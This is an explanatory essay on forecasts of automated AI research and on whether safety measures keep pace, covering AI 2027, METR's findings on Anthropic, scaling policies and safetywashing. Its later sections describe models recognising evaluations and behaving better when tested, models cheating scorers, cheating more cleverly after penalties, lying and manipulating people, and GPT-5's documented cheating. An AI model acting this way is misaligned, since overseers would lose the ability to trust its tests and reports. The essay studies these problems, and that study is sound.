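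The April revision did reflect events. METR's updated tests showed faster growth, and new models stayed on that trend. Coding agents had also become much more useful and popular. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release.

METR then published its report on Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues take to mean that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. All the participants in the update now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's date for a SAR is five years earlier than the date he gave eleven months before for an AC, which is an easier milestone.

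Several calculations support the new forecast:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up in work that staff report | Mid-2028 |
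| Running the full model and keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods use Anthropic's numbers from the same few months, and an error in those numbers would move several dates together. The last date also moves later if the forecasters assume that the speed-up was already 1.2 times in May, because it would then have been growing more gradually than in most of the simulations they kept.

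In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own earlier predictions. They estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the scenario. Counting each prediction separately, instead of first averaging within categories, gave 75 per cent. By July, new data had raised their main estimate to about 75 per cent as well.

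They overestimated some things and underestimated others. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year when they had predicted $18 billion, but it reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, four months later than the leading companies in the scenario. They were largely right that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and already changing programmers' work.

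The most important miss was the speed-up in AI research, which drives the explosion in the scenario. It was well behind schedule, mainly because the authors had overestimated it at the start. Nine months later, they judged it to be five months ahead of the scenario. The real speed-up may have changed a great deal in that time, but their way of estimating it has also changed, and much of the evidence behind the latest figure is not public.

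### Do the curves deserve this much trust?

In June 2025 titotal published a long examination of the model behind *AI 2027* and its code. He mainly criticised a version of the time-horizon curve in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date.

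The starting point then hardly affects the forecast. Suppose an AC needs a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The curve reaches that in 28 months from a horizon of 15 minutes, and in 39 months from a horizon of one second, which is 900 times shorter. On an ordinary exponential curve, starting from one second would add 44 months instead of 11. Because the result depends so little on what AI can do today, it is in effect built into the model's assumptions. titotal also found that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly, and that a graph the authors had shared did not come from the model.

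The authors accepted that the graph was wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo later graded their own forecast using both the intended curve and the mistaken one. Progress in time horizons had run at 1.04 times the pace of the intended curve but only 0.66 times that of the mistaken one, so people who relied on the published graph expected much faster progress than the model predicted.

They defended the bending curve by arguing that if AI eventually does better than people at tasks of every length, its horizon has to become infinite, which an exponential curve never does. The argument is right about the end point, but it doesn't show when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and the forecast date depends on both. The newer model lets users choose a curve that doesn't bend, and the project now relies less on time horizons.

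Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objected in 2025 to the 50 per cent success rate used in METR's best-known chart. An AI that fails half the time at hour-long tasks can't be left alone with them, so its 50 per cent horizon is a poor guide to whether it can replace a worker. The AI Futures Project uses the 80 per cent horizon instead, but many jobs require much higher reliability. If an AI has a horizon of 16 hours at 50 per cent and 4 hours at 80 per cent, the S-shaped curve that METR fits to such results would put its horizon at 99 per cent near ten minutes. If horizons doubled every four months, AIs would reach 99 per cent reliability a little over two years after they reached 50 per cent on tasks of the same length. An error of that size matters much more in a forecast for 2027 than in one for 2050.

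Naam calculates that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of the real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. A hundredfold gap is about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at the forecast's growth rate. The slow growth he finds in real work is a bigger problem for the forecast, because at that pace two more years wouldn't close the gap.

The newest objections concern the November forecast. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report is evidence only about automating AI research. People who expect AGI to take decades mostly doubt the next step, from a SAR to AI that beats experts in every field, because that may require data from outside AI research. He is right that the report leaves this question open. The forecasters describe how their model converts research ability into general ability as very rough, so their 35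 to 65 per cent probability of TED-AI before 2028 deserves much less confidence than their date for a SAR.

He also doubts the 1.7 figure. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more compute for experiments. According to a model that Tadepalli borrows from Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to buy that compute.

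OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or 40 per cent of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to doing research about 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. These figures are too low as an estimate of AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already a capable coding assistant, and OpenAI's researchers may benefit less than Anthropic's. They are still hard to reconcile with the sevenfold gain that Tadepalli had used earlier to explain METR's result. He calculates that with a gain that size, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best AI.

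Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, asks why a few new points on Anthropic's capability graph should change so many minds when the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people who fear the risks of superintelligence still think they are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

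The project replies that it has always promised to revise in both directions, and the record supports this. It moved its dates later in December 2025, which forecasters who only chased excitement would not have done, and earlier in April 2026. This doesn't address the size of the moves. Lifland's range in December already ran from mid-2027 at the 10th percentile to 2085 at the 90th, so the November date was at the early edge of what he thought plausible. That wide range described his knowledge better than the median, which most people quoted.

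A result with a prior probability of 4 per cent should change a forecast, but it should also raise doubts about the measurement. Suppose METR would report a speed-up of 1.7 times in 80 per cent of cases where it was real, and in 10 per cent of cases where it wasn't. The report would then raise the probability that the speed-up is real from 4 to 25 per cent. Keeping only the simulations that match 1.7 treats the estimate as true. The forecasters could reply that the 4 per cent was too low, and they do list several ways the model may have been wrong. That is a reasonable defence of the earlier date, but it is also a reason to trust the model less.

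### How earlier predictions turned out

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 such predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Twenty years seems to be a convenient distance because it is soon enough to interest people but too far off for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon. The experts' dates were much like the non-experts', and current predictions looked much like the ones that had already failed.

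Armstrong and Sotala also found that predicted dates for AI don't cluster just before the end of each predictor's expected life, as they should if predictors were hoping AI would save them from death. The writer Kevin Kelly named this supposed pattern the "Maes–Garreau law" in 2007. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds into computers expected the technology at about the time they would turn seventy. Critics still use the idea to dismiss short timelines, but this evidence doesn't support them.

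Ray Kurzweil has made far more checkable predictions than anyone else in the field. He reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 86 per cent correct or essentially correct. Armstrong then asked volunteers to assess 172 of them. They marked about 42 per cent as true or weakly true, and about as many as false or weakly false. Roughly two thirds of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were false. Many of his predictions failed because he expected people to adopt a technology sooner than they did. For example, he thought that by 2009 people would dictate most of the text they produced.

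Kurzweil's date for AGI looks better. Around 2000, he and Legg predicted that it would arrive in the late 2020s, based on when computers would match the processing power of the brain. The same method has also given dates from 2010 to 2050. In 1999, the roboticist Hans Moravec changed his prediction from 2010 to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's careful version in 2020 gave a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's later model gave 2040, but with updated figures for computing power and algorithms it now gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

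Until AGI exists, a prediction of its date can be proved wrong only by being too early. Simon's prediction was proved wrong in 1985, but nobody can yet show that 2050 is too late. The list of failed predictions is therefore long partly because only early dates could have failed so far, and it would look the same whether AGI were about to arrive or a century away.

Short-term forecasts about particular tests can be wrong in either direction, so they are a fairer guide to forecasters' recent judgement. Todd compared several sets of these forecasts, including his own from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, with the actual results.

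| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
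| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd thinks he was wrong partly because he assumed progress would slow towards its pre-2024 pace. He also treated each percentage point on a benchmark as equally hard to gain, when a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20.

The panel underestimated progress again this year. When the institute opened its survey on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart at about 4 hours. The experts' middle date for an eight-hour horizon, one doubling beyond Mythos Preview's, was 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

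The largest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts' researchers, answering in December 2024, thought AI would need about thirty years to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic published a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had produced with Claude. The Riemann proof has passed independent technical checks, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, has not accepted it. Even if both proofs have gaps, the researchers' date would look far too late.

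Company leaders' forecasts have been more accurate than their reputation suggests, though their dates tended to be too early. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen. Anthropic's forecast is a harder test. In March 2025 it told the American government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines that prediction sceptically. Only a few months remain, and AI has come much closer to that level in mathematics than in the sciences that depend on physical experiments.

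Predictions about society have also been worse than predictions about the technology. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and the rough size of the largest training run in 2024. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that these technical predictions held up but most of the political and cultural ones did not. Dates that depend on what governments and companies will allow are therefore less reliable.

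Forecasts that proved too early were mostly about complete human-level AI and how quickly people adopt new technology, while those that proved too late were mostly about mathematics, coding and other work that a computer can check. Forecasters who correct for recent mistakes should therefore choose an earlier date for when AI can do most of the checkable work in AI research. The same correction is much harder to justify for the date when AI can do every job, because that hasn't happened yet and so no forecast of it can have proved too late.

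## What would it mean for safety to keep pace?

People mean different things when they say safety should keep pace with capability, so a company could meet one definition while failing another. Knowing when AI might take over AI research is not enough to determine which safety measures have to be ready by then.

### Effort, deadlines and the order of invention

In the simplest sense, safety keeps pace if effort on it grows in proportion to effort on capability, so that when spending on capability doubles, spending on safety doubles too. Outsiders could check this by comparing budgets, staff or computing power, if companies published the figures. But a company that always assigns 5 per cent of its researchers to safety keeps pace in this sense even if their work achieves nothing.

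A stricter version requires each safety measure to work before the first AI system that needs it exists. For example, a filter that blocks help with biological weapons should be reliable before any model can give useful help. Success depends on lead time, the gap between the date when a measure passes its tests and the date when the dangerous ability arrives. A measure that is late by even a month fails, regardless of how much was spent on it.

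The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a broader version in 2002, which he called differential technological development. He advised slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. For instance, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many countries could build such weapons. Changing the order in which technologies are invented may be enough, without preventing any of them permanently. Applying the idea would mean asking whether each research project speeds up protection more than it speeds up danger.

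Bostrom's version matters most when there are several developers. A company can meet its own deadlines by holding back a model until the safeguards work, but if a rival releases a similar model without safeguards, the danger still arrives before the protection.

### Why acceleration matters

Suppose a safety method needs three years of work at a constant rate, and a dangerous capability is eight doublings of software efficiency away. If every doubling takes six months, the capability arrives in four years, a year after the safety work is finished. Suppose instead that AI does the research and the returns to research (r) are 2. If the first doubling still takes six months, all eight take about 19 months, and the safety work is little more than half done when the capability arrives.

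The table adds two cases in which safety work speeds up too. All times are in months.

| Case | Safety method ready | Dangerous capability arrives | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress in both | 36 | 48 | 12 |
| Only capability accelerates | 36 | 19.2 | −16.8 |
| Both accelerate equally | 17.9 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Both accelerate, but safety ends with a fixed six-month trial | 22.9 | 19.2 | −3.7 |

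If safety and capabilities work speed up equally, events happen in the same order, but the margin shrinks from a year to less than six weeks. A single step that nobody can speed up is then enough to make the safety method late.

Biology already provides an example. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial to test whether its models help people with dangerous biological work. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

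### A race between capability and oversight

Li and colleagues added a second equation to their growth model to describe this race. A is again AI capability, and S is the strength of oversight, which includes alignment, control and monitoring. A constant share θ of the automated researchers works on oversight and the rest on capability:

dA/dt = c A^(1−β) × ((1−θ)kA)^λ

dS/dt = cₛ S^(1−βₛ) × (θkA)^λₛ

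The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up capability work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The exponents λₛ and βₛ measure the same things for oversight, while c, cₛ and k are constants. Both kinds of research draw on the same workforce, which grows with A.

When capability is approaching a singularity, the outcome depends on whether λₛ − βₛ is larger or smaller than λ − β. With the illustrative values λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, λₛ − βₛ would have to match 0.39. The table assumes that ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both fields.

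| Effect of doubling the number of oversight researchers | λₛ | Oversight | Oversight relative to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 0.3 | Stops at a finite level | Falls towards zero |
| 1.6 times as fast | 0.7 | Grows without limit | Falls towards zero |
| 2.6 times as fast | 1.4 | Grows without limit | Settles at a fixed ratio |
| 3 times as fast | 1.6 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

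The share θ affects the final ratio only in the third row. In the other rows, raising θ from 5 to 50 per cent changes the dates and the size of the gap, but not which side eventually pulls ahead. This is a serious problem for the effort version of keeping pace, because safety can receive a constant share of a growing workforce and still fall further behind.

The share of researchers working on oversight still matters. With these values, putting half of them on oversight multiplies the time to the singularity by 2.6, from about 17 months to 44, which is long enough for the three-year safety project to finish at its original speed. Li and colleagues make the same general point, that a policy can change how much time people have without changing the eventual outcome of the equations.

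They also considered moving more researchers to oversight as AI improves. If 47 per cent work on oversight when capability reaches ten times its starting level, and 85 per cent at a thousand times, the singularity turns into ordinary exponential growth. Oversight may still fall behind capability. In one example, almost the entire workforce eventually moves to oversight, but ideas for improving it run out so quickly that it grows only tenfold whenever capability grows a hundredfold.

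Nobody has measured λₛ or βₛ, and a single number for oversight is a large simplification. A system twice as capable may not need twice as much oversight, or it may need a method nobody has invented. Li and colleagues present the ratio as a modelling assumption and recommend measuring how productive oversight research is, as well as its funding.

### If-then commitments

AI companies have mostly adopted the deadline version. A developer describes a dangerous ability in advance, known as a capability threshold, and commits to having stronger safeguards in place if a model reaches it. People who disagree about timelines can support the same commitment, since it applies whether a model reaches the threshold in 2027 or 2050. But the developer has to recognise when a model has reached the threshold, know which safeguards would be enough, and be willing to wait if those safeguards aren't ready.

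Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 required stricter protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it didn't yet know what such models would be like. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

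Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of the revisions. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and allows six months between full evaluations instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Divides that threshold into automating entry-level AI research and dramatically accelerating progress |
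| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the unilateral pledge to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause voluntarily |

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month, just after narrowing the security requirement with an exception for insider threats. The exception may have been reasonable, but it shows that a company that writes its own commitments can meet a deadline by weakening the requirements.

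### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic justifies this change with a collective-action argument: if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic also argues that a single company cannot achieve some later safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

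Anthropic still commits to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead, and the delay lasts only as long as the lead. The second is when all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic must then at least match them. Neither condition applies in a close race with one careless rival, which is also when safety work is likely to have the least time.

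Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described Anthropic's old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The policy advocate Nathan Calvin lists the change among his complaints about the company, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin is right that the change removed a commitment people could have held Anthropic to. The company can still pause voluntarily, and in November 2026 it postponed a training run by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

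The collective-action argument is reasonable, but it doesn't account for part of what the pledge achieved. A company that can't launch its next model without a safeguard has a strong reason to finish the safeguard. Anthropic itself counts this as a success of its earlier policy, which led it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests.

Version 3.0 replaces some of this pressure with public goals and risk reports every three to six months, some of which outsiders must review. One goal was an automated method for finding ways around those filters that would match or exceed all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people to report such weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic's (2026) archive of former goals, shows that the company finished it in October 2026, almost three months before the target date. That is good progress, but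 a calendar date isn't tied to what models can do, so a safeguard finished ahead of schedule can still come too late if capability accelerates.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, within months of Anthropic's policy. The April 2025 version tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. This distinction matters for an intelligence explosion because a company could use an unreleased model to build its successor.

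Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds for automated research. Anthropic's version 3.0 sets its threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a sustained speed-up in which a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A company that waited for a fivefold speed-up would have much less time to react than one that acted at a twofold speed-up.

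OpenAI's framework also says that the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Both companies' commitments therefore depend partly on what their rivals do.

### When safety research is capability research

All this assumes that people can tell safety progress from capability progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks distinguish the two. They scored 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests and combined the results into one capability score per model, which explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means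 the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to be less safe on that benchmark.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
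| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

Capability tests correlate with one another at about 68 per cent on average, so the first three benchmarks are hard to distinguish from ordinary measures of capability. A company could train a larger model and present its higher scores on them as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They found the same overlap in research on scalable oversight, which is meant to help people supervise AI that knows more than they do. Researchers often tested their methods on difficult question-answering, and "scalable oversight" increasingly came to describe ways of making models better at mathematics.

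The choice of measure can also reverse the result. Calibration, for example, means having the right amount of confidence in one's answers. Across language models, one standard measure of it, the Brier score, had a 96 per cent correlation with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20 per cent.

A safety property can be worth having even if it correlates highly with capability. If larger models really do give fewer false answers, that part of safety keeps pace without extra work. The correlation could also arise because companies that spend more on scale spend more on safety training too. But this can't explain the whole correlation, since TruthfulQA scores still had a 70 per cent correlation with capability among models that had not yet had chat training.

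The negative correlations are more worrying because they suggest that scale alone makes some problems worse. They also show that safety and capability can be separated, at least in principle. Ren and colleagues want researchers to look for differential safety progress, meaning methods that improve safety more than they improve everything else. This is close to Bostrom's idea, applied to individual research projects.

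Safetywashing affects the effort version of keeping pace most, because a company can label the same project as safety or capabilities research. It affects the deadline version less, because if a filter stops dangerous requests in time, it meets the deadline even if the research behind it also made the model more useful.

### Recognising a threshold in time

Deadlines have a different weakness, which is that a developer may find out that a model has crossed a threshold only after people have started using it. Anthropic found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. In the month it released version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that ruling out the threshold for automated research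 was becoming increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective judgement than the company would like.

Version 3.1 clarifies that the threshold means doubling the rate of overall progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. It is still hard to tell whether that has happened, because METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. The cause of any doubling would also be uncertain, since the earlier speed-up that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models suggests that the rate of overall progress could almost double with little help from AI.

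The usual reply is to act early. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without proof they were needed, and promised to report on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer can also leave a safety margin by testing for abilities somewhat below the dangerous level. Anthropic tried this in its first policy, but later admitted that some of its tests weren't designed to establish the margin and that it couldn't predict the margin confidently.

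Precaution protects against a late warning only if the safeguards already exist. An uncertain result gives other companies and governments little reason to take burdensome action. The safety margin also has to grow as progress accelerates. With tests six months apart, an ability that doubles every six months grows twofold between tests, while one that doubles every month grows 64-fold.

### Safety depends on use as well as on the model

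A more fundamental criticism is that danger depends on more than capability. Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) divides an AI system's effect on the world into what it can work out, what it already knows, and what it has permission and tools to do. A mediocre system that controls a power grid could do far more harm than a brilliant one with no access to anything. Amodei likewise argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI.

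Luuk tested the idea in a simulation where agents search for discoveries by choosing which hypothesis to test. More intelligent agents choose better, but each test takes the same time for every agent. In a purely digital setting, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps required outside authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. This suggests that developers can improve safety by restricting a model's access, even before they know how to make the model trustworthy.

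The exact numbers deserve little weight because clever agents in the simulation can't design a faster test or trick someone into granting permission, and their assigned intelligence levels limit the advantage to nine times from the start. Luuk also acknowledges that the protection is weaker in digital work, including most AI research, where tests are quick.

Anthropic has accepted part of this criticism. One threshold in version 3.0 applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could make a later catastrophe more likely through sabotage. A company can therefore cross it by giving an existing model more responsibility, without training a more capable one. Automating AI research means giving AI this kind of access, so the restrictions that make a system safer would also slow the research.

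## Is safety keeping pace now?

Judged by deadlines, safety is falling behind at the leading companies, though not in every area. Safeguards against misuse by the public have mostly been ready in time. Companies have had less success testing their most capable models, making them behave as intended, and confining them to the systems where they are supposed to work. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have published much about their own failures. Companies that publish less could be doing better or much worse.

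### Tests that stop giving clear answers

METR's time-horizon test has nearly run out of difficult tasks, so its results for the best models are very uncertain. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The top of that range is about 6.5 times the bottom, which equals almost eleven months of progress if horizons double every four months.

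When tests saturate, a company has to argue from weaker evidence. In May, METR agreed with Anthropic's February risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But METR found that the report's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, a problem that harder tasks would not solve. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models had begun to distinguish tests from real use more often. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1 per cent of real situations, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. In a thousand tests it would misbehave about once instead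 of ten times, so its developer would think it ten times safer than it is.

Evaluation awareness matters a great deal to Anthropic's case for its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers several kinds of misalignment. The most serious is a severe, undetected flaw that runs through all of a model's behaviour. Anthropic thinks its defences would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had such a flaw, so it relies mainly on its claim that the flaw is "very unlikely" to exist.

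Anthropic supports that claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, exercises with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained the new models, and direct tests of their alignment. Each alone makes the flaw only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four such arguments can add up to "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent, but these may not be. If models can hide a flaw from tests, the earlier models could have hidden one too, which would weaken two of the arguments at once. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of the report, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

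Testing also takes time. Zvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covers models only up to 15 July, and METR didn't publish its review of the section on automated research until 5 November. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it used to make in more than seven months. METR concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but Anthropic had trained better models by the time the review was published.

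### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic can reach its threshold for automated research in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which nobody claims it has. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the doubling counts only if Anthropic observes or expects it, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has made without such help.

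Its public position changed several times in three months.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI has not yet sped up research by a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version of the same report | The best estimate is just below 2, but a figure above 2 is plausible |
| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
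| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | Anthropic has met it |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two August versions. In the private one, Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought its best estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was true, but it hid how close Anthropic thought it was to a factor of 2.

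METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it had not. According to Zvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' later findings and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed it.

The choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement. METR's central estimates put Anthropic's pace in October at 1.9 times its historical pace, or nearly double, but at only about 1.6 times what it would have been without AI.

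Ord thinks even 1.9 is too high. After allowing for the one-off effect of Mythos's larger training run, he gets an acceleration of about 1.4. Rodriguez quotes a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. He may well be right, but his reply is of little help to readers who can't see the redacted evidence.

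Anthropic's filing of 10 November avoids most of this argument. The company based its decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". That is a sensible way to use an early-warning threshold, because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for them will usually act late. Anthropic admitted in the previous version of the prospectus that it had identified a significant acceleration only after it happened.

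But outsiders will find these expectations hard to check. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw some of the forecasts but could not publish them. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. On 5 November, McCandlish promised an analysis that, according to ETV Bharat, was supposed to cover how the company measured up to its policy. Anthropic gave the answer five days later in a document for investors.

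Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop anything. Its policy describes plans to record all critical AI development activity, use AI to search those records for insider threats from people or models, assess alignment more systematically, and make security much stronger. Under the deadline version of keeping pace, these measures should have been working before the company crossed the threshold. Anthropic has said only that it is evaluating the implications. In the same filing, it warns that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes over more of the work, a danger the monitoring plan is supposed to address.

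### How training can teach cheating

In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano explained why alignment might be getting harder. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind modern chatbots. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself.

Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores. Developers reinforce the attempts that score well. Because no scorer is perfect, these include some that cheat, perhaps by satisfying the checks without doing the work. A model can therefore learn to pursue the score instead of the task, and a more capable model can find more ways to get it. According to Christiano, this is why models increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people.

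He warns that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. Suppose that 80 of 100 high-scoring attempts are honest, 15 contain cheating that the developer detects, and 5 contain cheating that it misses. Penalising the 15 may eliminate all the cheating the developer can detect, but the other 5 still earn full marks. The developer would then find no cheating, even though a quarter of the original amount remained.

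How bad this is depends on how much hidden cheating there is and whether the habit spreads to other situations. Hidden cheating is hard to measure, but visible cheating is well documented. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes many cases of cheating found when METR had another AI review GPT-5's reasoning. The same review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, so a model can cheat without a long-term plan to deceive its developers.

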